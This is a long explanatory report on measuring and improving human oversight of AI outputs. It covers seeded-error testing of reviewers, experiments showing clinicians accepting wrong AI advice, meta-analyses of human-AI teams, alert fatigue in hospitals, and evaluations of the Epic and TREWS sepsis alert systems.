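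Researchers did eliminate the effect by asking observers to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But that task produces a suspect in every display, and when another team then asked observers to decide whether the suspect was a real target, the effect returned. A rule that makes reviewers name the weakest part of every AI output might have the same problem.

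The effect suggests that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as a model improves, though the total number they miss need not rise. If the 2005 figures applied to AI outputs, reviewers of 500 outputs would miss about 17 of the 250 errors made by a terrible model, and one or two of the 5 made by a good one. But an organisation that tested its reviewers on a batch in which half the outputs were wrong would expect them to catch 93% of errors in daily use, when they would catch only 70% of the good model's errors.

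These percentages may not carry over to AI outputs. Finding an object in a cluttered picture differs from judging whether a paragraph is correct, and some experiments in which people judge one item at a time show nearly the opposite pattern. When examples of a category become rare, people may start to count borderline cases as members. Feedback seems to influence which pattern appears. Reviewers of AI output often get little feedback, which is one reason to test them directly.

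### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

Ordinary logs can't show the hit rate, because they don't record the errors that everybody missed. An organisation can estimate it with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases.

Airport baggage screening offers a working precedent for measuring oversight. Becker and colleagues describe threat image projection, which many countries require. The software inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. If the screener detects it, the system immediately identifies it as a test. Airports record each screener's performance, and anyone who falls below the required standard in a given month must take remedial training.

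A hospital could similarly take old scans whose diagnoses were confirmed by later tests, attach a wrong AI reading to some of them, mix them into a radiologist's list and record whether she corrected the reading. A software team could add a known bug to an AI-written change. Both would have to reveal and remove each seed immediately, so that it didn't affect a patient's treatment or end up in released software.

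#### How many seeds an estimate needs

A few seeded errors reveal little. If reviewers catch 7 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true hit rate runs from about 40% to 89%, which could mean anything from poor to excellent. The approximate number of seeds for a chosen margin of error, *m*, is:

*n* = 1.96² × *H*(1 − *H*) / *m*²

For a hit rate near 70%, about 80 seeds give a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way, and about 320 give a margin of 5. With 80 seeds, the reviewer's d′ could be between about 1.5 and 2.1, even if the false alarm rate is known to be exactly 10%.

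At 10 seeds per 500 outputs, a team needs 4,000 outputs to place 80 seeds. Reliably detecting a drop in the hit rate from 80% to 70% after a model update would take roughly 290 seeds before the update and 290 after it, or 14,500 outputs in each period. A large department can pool its reviewers' results, but the estimate then describes the department as a whole and can mask one careless reviewer.

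d′ can't be calculated directly from perfect scores, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study of people who judged whether images showed hazards, uses a common correction that replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/*n* and a rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. A reviewer who catches all of 10 seeds therefore receives a hit rate of 0.95, and one who catches all of 20 receives 0.975. The second reviewer's d′ is higher partly because she was tested on more seeds.

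The false alarm rate is easier to estimate. Since most real outputs are correct, the share of unseeded outputs that a reviewer rejects is close to *F*. In the example above, it would be 11.2%, slightly above the true rate of 10%. Experts could recheck a sample of the rejections to narrow the difference.

#### How seeds change the reviewer

Seeded errors can also improve performance. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. In one version, they scattered another 50 displays among these, all with a T and followed by feedback. In another, they inserted a single block of 50 displays with feedback in the middle, half of them with a T. Among 102 participants, both versions raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Participants also searched slightly longer before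 answering that there was no target. A later experiment suggested that the added displays helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports less favourable results from earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, who tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues say only that their experiments support a possible direct benefit for real baggage screening, because their participants searched for letters.

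If seeds make reviewers more alert, the measured hit rate applies only while the seeding continues. Adding 10 seeds to 500 outputs with 10 real errors nearly doubles the error rate, from 2% to 3.9%. More seeds would give a precise estimate sooner but make the test less like ordinary work.

The seeds must also resemble the real errors. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the added displays. This is a particular problem with adaptive systems. A hospital that builds its seeds from last year's mistakes may help its reviewers find those mistakes but learn nothing about the new ones that an updated model makes. If the seeds are easier to spot than real errors, the hit rate will also overstate how well reviewers catch real errors.

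Seeds in a reviewer's list also can't measure what never reaches her, such as patients just below the alert threshold. A hospital has to find such cases by checking a random sample of unflagged patients or by following all patients' outcomes.

### Two standards of success

A good hit rate doesn't prove that a hospital makes better decisions with both the person and the AI. The EDPS defines effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, which implies a comparison with what would have happened without it.

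*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests that oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together perform better than the AI alone, or if they perform no worse than the person without AI. Suppose doctors alone diagnose 80% of cases correctly. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a combined score of 85% meets only the second criterion. If the AI is right 60% of the time, a combined score of 70% meets only the first. In the paper's experiment on heart sounds, the assisted doctors failed one criterion or the other at every level of AI reliability.

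The right criterion depends on what the hospital would do otherwise. If it would let the AI act alone, the first criterion matters most, because it shows whether the reviewer adds anything. If doctors would do the work themselves, the second shows whether the AI harms their performance. Gaube and colleagues also describe a more demanding goal, synergy, in which the person and the AI together outperform either alone. Their least demanding level of effectiveness is handover, in which the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence.

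When errors are rare, the first criterion can be unreasonably hard to meet if performance is measured by accuracy alone. The skilled reviewer in the earlier example catches 7 of 10 errors, but only 89.6% of her decisions are correct, compared with 98% for the AI alone. She prevents 7 errors but wrongly rejects 49 correct outputs, so she improves on the AI if a missed error does more than 7 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. That condition is easily met if a rejection only sends the case to a colleague for a second look, but it may not be if a rejection delays urgent treatment.

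Both criteria require information that hospitals often lack. To score the AI alone, someone has to know the right answer, but when a model predicts deterioration, the response to its alert can obscure that answer. If a nurse acts on a correct warning and the patient stays well, the records may count the alert as false.

The second criterion requires a baseline of unaided performance. Schlicker and colleagues obtained one by having half of the participants classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation. A hospital could have clinicians do the same on a random sample of cases, though this would take more time. It would also need to keep a baseline from before it introduced the AI. If clinicians' skills fade with disuse, their unaided performance declines, and the AI-assisted team can pass the second criterion without having improved.

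### Measuring the reviewer's load

Organisations can also measure the demand on reviewers, in the hope of intervening before they start to miss errors. The simplest measure is the time available per output. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The exercise was part of a design workshop and did not measure how many errors participants caught, but it illustrates how easily an organisation can assign more review than people can do.

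The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their performance, effort and frustration. It is inexpensive and works for almost any job, but it relies on memory and self-assessment, and the results come too late to help during the task. A reviewer who has stopped paying attention may also report that her shift was easy.

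A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. For example, a researcher asks the reviewer to press a button whenever a light comes on, and slower responses suggest that the main task is taking more of her attention. This works in a simulator, but on a ward the extra task would distract the nurse. Physiological measures avoid this distraction. Conklin and colleagues cite research that estimated load with better than 90% accuracy in the laboratory, but it relied on eye trackers and sensors worn on the body.

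They propose using telemetry instead, data that equipment already records. Their example is a submarine sailor reviewing cybersecurity alerts while operating the combat system. Software would rate his load as high if, for instance, the vessel were tracking more than 15 nearby contacts or had made at least three manoeuvres in the past hour. It would then hold back low-value alerts, record what it had hidden, and regularly send him some cases anyway so that he stayed in practice.

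A hospital could try the same with the number of patients per nurse, unanswered alerts and hours since the shift began. But Conklin and colleagues present the link between such data and worse reviewing as a hypothesis, and their thresholds still need calibration. People may also learn to approve whatever the software sends them if it handles more cases on its own whenever they are busy.

Workload measures cannot replace the hit rate, because an experienced reviewer may catch most errors under heavy pressure while a bored one may miss them. Workload data become useful when an organisation combines them with seeded errors and can see at what workload its own reviewers start to miss errors.

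### Why few organisations use these measures routinely

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with empirical tests of the people doing the oversight. An auditor using a checklist might confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have heard of automation bias. This is quick, but the auditor may certify oversight that doesn't work. Empirical tests are expensive and require specialists to design the study and interpret the results, and the findings may not apply to another setting. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat them, for example whether it should do so after every model update or change of staff. They suggest combining the two, with an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result.

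Testing is easier in airport screening because governments require it, the threats are known in advance, and the software can insert the same image at any checkpoint. Hospitals and software teams would first have to agree on what counts as an error and then pay experts to build realistic examples. Staff might also resist, since they could reasonably fear that a low score would be used to blame them for a workload that somebody else set. Reporting results by team at first might ease that fear, and pooling them would also produce a usable estimate sooner.

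## Controlled experiments on people checking AI output

In an experiment, researchers can decide which AI outputs are wrong and count how many of the wrong ones people accept, which few hospitals do. On average, people do better with AI help than without it, but they accept many of the AI's errors and may not notice when a system that used to work starts to fail.

### A heart-sound system that gradually failed

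Schlicker and colleagues asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 more experienced physicians. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its advice by hand so that its accuracy fell every ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the audio, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

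Participants' average accuracy with the AI's advice fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. Since all the advice in the last ten was wrong and only two answers were possible, participants followed it 42% of the time. Their unaided accuracy, which the researchers measured in half the group, held steady. From the eleventh recording on, participants would have done better without the AI.

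After the experiment, which included ten wrong recommendations in a row, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think for themselves before they can accept a recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help. It made no difference overall, but in the last ten recordings, the participants who judged first scored 52%, close to chance, while those who saw the advice first scored 65%.

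The researchers' tentative explanation is that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their own first judgements had fallen significantly by the third set of ten recordings, although those judgements were as accurate as before. Their trust in the system did not fall significantly until the fourth set. Reviewers who make a first judgement can compare it with the AI's answer, but a mismatch doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

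Deferring to the AI can seem sensible. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time and assumes that their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, she should expect the AI to be right about 86% of the time. Her mistake is to keep believing that the AI is 96% accurate. If it were, they would disagree on about 2 recordings in 10, but once the AI is always wrong, they disagree on 8 in 10. A busy doctor may not count the disagreements, but software can, so first judgements could help a hospital detect a failing system even if they don't help the doctor who makes them. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual physicians to detect malfunctions.

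The experiment covered one small part of a diagnosis, in a laboratory, without a patient or any other clinical information. The system always failed in the same order and very quickly, so the researchers can't rule out that the order affected the results. For the last ten recordings, they can't separate the effects of the wrong advice and the mismatched picture. More than a third of the participants were students, although experience did not affect the results. Real malfunctions may be subtler or come and go, and clinicians face fatigue and time pressure, so the researchers expect oversight to be harder in practice.

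### Trained physicians and a chatbot's mistakes

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran two randomised trials with physicians already trained in AI. In the 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

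Physicians offered sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice, so the gap on the other three was probably larger.

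The trial had no group that worked without the chatbot, which makes the gap harder to interpret. Some of it may come from physicians believing the errors, and some from their not having the correct advice that the other group received. The trial shows that even trained physicians do worse with flawed advice than with correct advice, but not that flawed advice is worse than none.

The follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy on 72 physicians. It again used six cases, three with deliberate errors in the advice, which this time came from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw the advice alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different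 families. The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This remedy uses AI to check AI, and the physician then decides how much weight to give the result. It probably works by directing her attention to the doubtful cases, which the heart-sound participants had no way to identify. But the researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's answers, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. If several models do make the same mistake, a green light could make it more convincing. The trial also tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The benefit could be anywhere from trivial to substantial, and the results come from a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed.

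### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors who see how their patients fare might correct a faulty system over time. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, PLOS Digital Health, July 2026) reports two experiments that tested this, with 105 and 118 doctors recruited online. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

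The patients' labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
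| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In both experiments, the doctors treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and rated the drug about 20 points higher for them. Their treatment decisions may have made the label harder to correct, because a doctor who rarely treats one group learns little about how the drug works in it. Consistent with this, doctors who gave the drug to more of the "less sensitive" patients also rated it more effective for them, although Vinas and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't establish causation. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' attitudes to AI nor their views of the system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

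The AI label can explain the difference between the two groups but not the whole mistake about the useless drug. People often credit a treatment for recoveries that would have happened anyway, and the experiment had no condition without labels, so it can't show how much the AI added to this error. Vinas and colleagues also accept that deferring to the label could be reasonable. The doctors had no prior knowledge of the disease or reason to think the system was unvalidated, and they usually work in settings where they are right to follow established classifications. Still, each doctor saw 60 outcomes immediately after the decisions. In a hospital, outcomes often arrive weeks later or go to a different department, so the mistake would be harder to correct.

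### Cancers that the software does not mark

In the mammogram experiment cited by the EDPS, wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of 27 radiologists, but experience considerably limited the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. It also reports that inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, so they still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

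A 2026 study in Radiology looked at what happens when the AI fails to mark a cancer. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 with false negatives and 14 with false positives. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI gave a false negative. Gaze measurements showed that they also looked at these cases less closely.

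### Time pressure and workload

Few experiments vary the conditions under which doctors review AI output. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with advice from an AI system. The researchers imposed a time limit on half of the images. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, and participants moved further towards the AI's figure. The AI still improved their performance overall and reduced the harm from time pressure.

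Experiments outside medicine also had mixed results. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people under the greatest time pressure followed a facial recognition system more often and benefited most from it. They were not significantly more likely to accept its errors, but the simulated system made few errors, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high pressure, mainly because participants missed more targets. Accuracy was slightly lower with an automated aid than without one. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier studies in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and others in which it reduced reliance.

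A time limit on each case is also only one part of workload. None of these three experiments varied how many cases were waiting, how many hours a participant had already worked or what other duties they had to handle at the same time. Experiments that do this with professionals who review AI output appear to be rare. This gap is serious because reviewer overload is the problem cited most consistently in surveys of the field, and a hospital that wants to know how many alerts a nurse can handle has almost no experimental evidence to use.

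### Averages across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, so that studies with different scales could be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

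People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI again 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

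Later evidence qualifies the average but does not reverse it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, an update on generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results could be used for the second comparison.

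AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers for this update. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company checked another 30. That model found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but with a sample of only 30, up to about 10% of papers could still contain such errors. The researchers call for larger independent audits.

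A reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still prevent the most harmful errors, so these results do not show that human review is useless. People may also have information that the AI lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information about the patient, or both. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI predictions did not improve it on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

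Relying too little on AI can do as much harm as relying on it too much. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians with access to a chatbot scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. A remedy that only makes reviewers more suspicious would worsen this problem, because reviewers need help telling good advice from bad.

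### Which remedies help

Cognitive forcing had a good record before the heart-sound experiment. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to consider why it might be wrong. People often found the most effective versions the most frustrating. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes that forcing works more reliably than explanations in tasks with a single decision, but it also cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric violence risk in which three kinds of forcing all failed. Making people think helps only if they know enough to recognise the error and trust their own conclusion.

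According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with a total of 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without it. A citation to the relevant page of a document meets this condition well. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked court filings for missing or invalid requirements were 5.3 points more accurate with an AI assistant that cited its sources, and significantly faster on most requirements. However, the filings contained few defects, so the gain is weak evidence of how many defective filings reviewers would catch with the assistant.

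Medical images are harder to explain. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study in which heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI, reduced junior radiologists' biased decisions on manipulated cases from 41.7% to 20.0%. In an experiment reported by Euronews (2024), physicians were right only 23.6% of the time when the AI gave a wrong diagnosis with a local explanation, which points to part of the image. They tended to trust such explanations quickly, whether or not the AI was correct.

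People who check AI agents' work have a similar problem with long records of the agents' steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that participants missed small but consequential errors in such records. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Greater confidence without greater accuracy could make reviewers less careful next time.

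In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence had a significant effect. In the 2026 update, however, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The update covers only generative AI, whose explanations may be easier to follow, but studies with explanations may also differ from those without them in other ways.

Accuracy cues are useful only if they are current. The 96% accuracy cue in the heart-sound experiment may have led doctors to distrust their own correct judgements. Model drift and updates create the same risk. The ratings in the 2026 chatbot trial referred to individual cases, so a physician could use them to spot a bad answer from a usually good system.

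The evidence for training is weaker. Both of Qazi's trials enrolled only physicians with AI training, so they show that trained physicians can still be misled by wrong advice, but not how much training helps. More experienced pathologists and radiologists relied less on wrong advice in the experiments above, but a hospital's course on AI can't provide years of medical practice.

| Remedy | Seems to help when | Known failures | Cost |
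|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | The reviewer trusts her own judgement enough to keep it | Heart sounds; psychiatric risk | Time on every case; frustration |
| Explanations | Checking them is easier than doing the task | Convincing explanations of wrong diagnoses | Reading time |
| Accuracy cues | They are current and specific to the case | An outdated overall figure | Someone has to produce and update them |
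| Training | Not established by these trials | Physicians misled after 20 hours of training | Staff time; may need repeating after updates |

### What short experiments leave out

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in a system that a hospital would knowingly keep. The AI's advice was wrong for half of the heart-sound recordings, and for half of the cases given to physicians who received flawed chatbot advice. Researchers need many errors to get a usable result from a short session. Errors are rarer in routine work, so the low-prevalence effect may lead reviewers there to catch a smaller share of them than these participants did. Frequent errors should make a failing system easier to notice, which makes the 12.5% in the heart-sound experiment more worrying.

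Professionals also behave differently in a test than in routine work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read a set of mammograms that contained many more cancers than usual. Without AI, they detected markedly more of the cancers than the original screening had, but also raised markedly more false alarms. In terms of detection theory, their criterion had probably shifted, perhaps because they expected to find cancer.

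An hour-long session also can't show how reviewers change over months. They might learn where the system tends to go wrong and get better at catching its errors. They might also come to trust it too much, or lose skills they no longer practise, as later evidence from colonoscopy suggests. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments, in which AI systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance over time. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, participants were less able to detect even obvious errors. Faas and colleagues call for studies that follow people who regularly do oversight work, since it normally continues over many sessions.

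Most of these experiments also required participants to answer every case. A nurse on a busy ward can leave an alert unopened or dismiss it without looking at the patient, and only the hospital's records can show how often that happens.

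## Alert fatigue and skill loss observed in hospitals

Hospital software usually records each alert it displays, so researchers can study how clinicians respond during ordinary work. A log entry typically gives the time, the patient, the type of alert, the recipient and the button the recipient clicked. Researchers can link the entry to the rest of the health record to see whether a test or a drug order followed. They look for signs of fatigue, such as lower acceptance among clinicians who receive more alerts, or acceptance that falls in the months after a new alert goes live.

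A click on an alert is only a rough sign of attention. A doctor may dismiss an alert and order the recommended test an hour later, or accept an alert without reading it. Alert logs also leave out interruptions and time pressure.

### Too many alerts, or too many useless ones

Clinicians may dismiss alerts because of overload, when they receive more than they have time to consider. They may also dismiss them because of learned distrust, when they have time but have found that a particular alert is usually useless. These problems need different remedies, since extra staff would reduce overload but do little about distrust.

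Few studies had tested explanations of alert fatigue when Ancker, Edwards and colleagues published *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). They analysed about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City received between January 2010 and June 2013. The reminders recommended care such as vaccines and cancer screening, and the drug alerts warned of allergies and interactions. The median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

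Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept reminders for each additional one they received per visit, so a clinician who accepted 20% at three reminders per visit would be expected to accept about 14% at four. About a quarter of reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year, and acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. Acceptance did not detectably vary with the number of patients or visits a clinician handled.

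Ancker and colleagues also tested desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert simply because they have seen it many times. They followed six new reminders and found that responses peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccine reminder. Many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season, which could explain the decline. Six reminders are a small sample, however, and an earlier trial cited in the paper found that responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

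Ancker and colleagues compared overload with desensitisation, but their study can't separate overload from learned distrust. They treat repeated alerts as a source of overload because clinicians have to read and dismiss them, but a clinician who has seen the same unhelpful reminder three times also has good reason to distrust it. When clinicians overrode a drug alert the first time, they overrode later repeats for that patient 99.9% of the time. The researchers also mention a related habit, probability matching, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as they expect it to be right.

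Later interviews suggest that clinicians can distrust alerts without feeling fatigued by them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician said of ineffective alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A survey of fatigue would not detect that the alerts had stopped working for this clinician. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients continuously, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies on alerting, and in some of them staff had deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms.

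Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing how the same clinician responds to the same alert on quiet and busy days, or by changing an alert's accuracy while keeping the number of alerts constant. Most hospital studies do neither. When a hospital removes inaccurate alerts, it reduces the number of alerts and raises their average accuracy at the same time.

### The Epic sepsis model and its successor

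The clinicians in Ancker's study received alerts from fixed rules. Machine learning was expected to make alerts more selective. One of the most widely used machine learning alert systems is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of health record software. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning that it had a 63% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Random guessing would give 50%. At the threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Of the 843 septic patients it flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics.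 The hospital would therefore have had to look into about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

Epic had reported much better performance. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the study said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis onset, based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations.

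These figures describe a model that Epic has since replaced. Version 2, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* dates to November 2022, uses a different kind of algorithm and learns from each hospital's own records. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, which may have hurt its performance elsewhere. An antibiotic order often means a doctor already suspects an infection.

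*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1 and 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 performed better at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients version 2 flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1.

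| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | High scores per correct one, within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

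The last two columns differ so much because the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. Counting by patient, a hospital has to evaluate four to eight people to find one with sepsis, but if every high score triggers an alert, staff have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that develops within 12 hours. A supplier and a nurse could therefore describe the same model very differently and both be accurate.

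The table also shows why a hospital can't just copy another's threshold. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases in Michigan, while Emory could use a threshold of 37. Oregon had the highest share of correct flags because sepsis was more common there, even though its AUC was lower than Emory's or MetroHealth's.

Even version 2 gives no reliable warning for some patients. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to discard scores from the first hour if a blood count was not yet available, which excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases. The alerts were also live during the study and may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. This would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues did not examine whether clinicians acted on the alerts or patients did better. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still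 using version 1.

### A sepsis system that doctors answered

Johns Hopkins had more success with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which it ran at five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington, D.C., area. Between April 2018 and March 2020, the system screened 469,419 patient encounters and flagged 6.7% of them, including 82% of the patients researchers later identified as having sepsis. About one in four flagged patients had sepsis by the researchers' criteria.

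Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of the flagged patients, 73% within three hours. The hospitals had set the threshold separately at each site, explained the tool to staff before launch and piloted it with some of them first. The alert appeared inside the health record with the reasons for the warning and a prompt to record whether the patient had sepsis. The software also suppressed untrustworthy alerts in several ways. With so many measures combined, the results can't show which produced the high response rate.

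Doctors ordered the first antibiotic 1.85 hours sooner (adjusted median) when they confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours than when they dismissed it or did not evaluate it. The alert did not necessarily save that time, because a doctor who confirms sepsis already believes the patient needs antibiotics, while one who dismisses the alert usually doesn't. Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss alerts for septic patients without typical symptoms, who would probably have waited longer for treatment even without TREWS. The study was observational, and a trial that randomly showed or withheld the alert would remove this problem.

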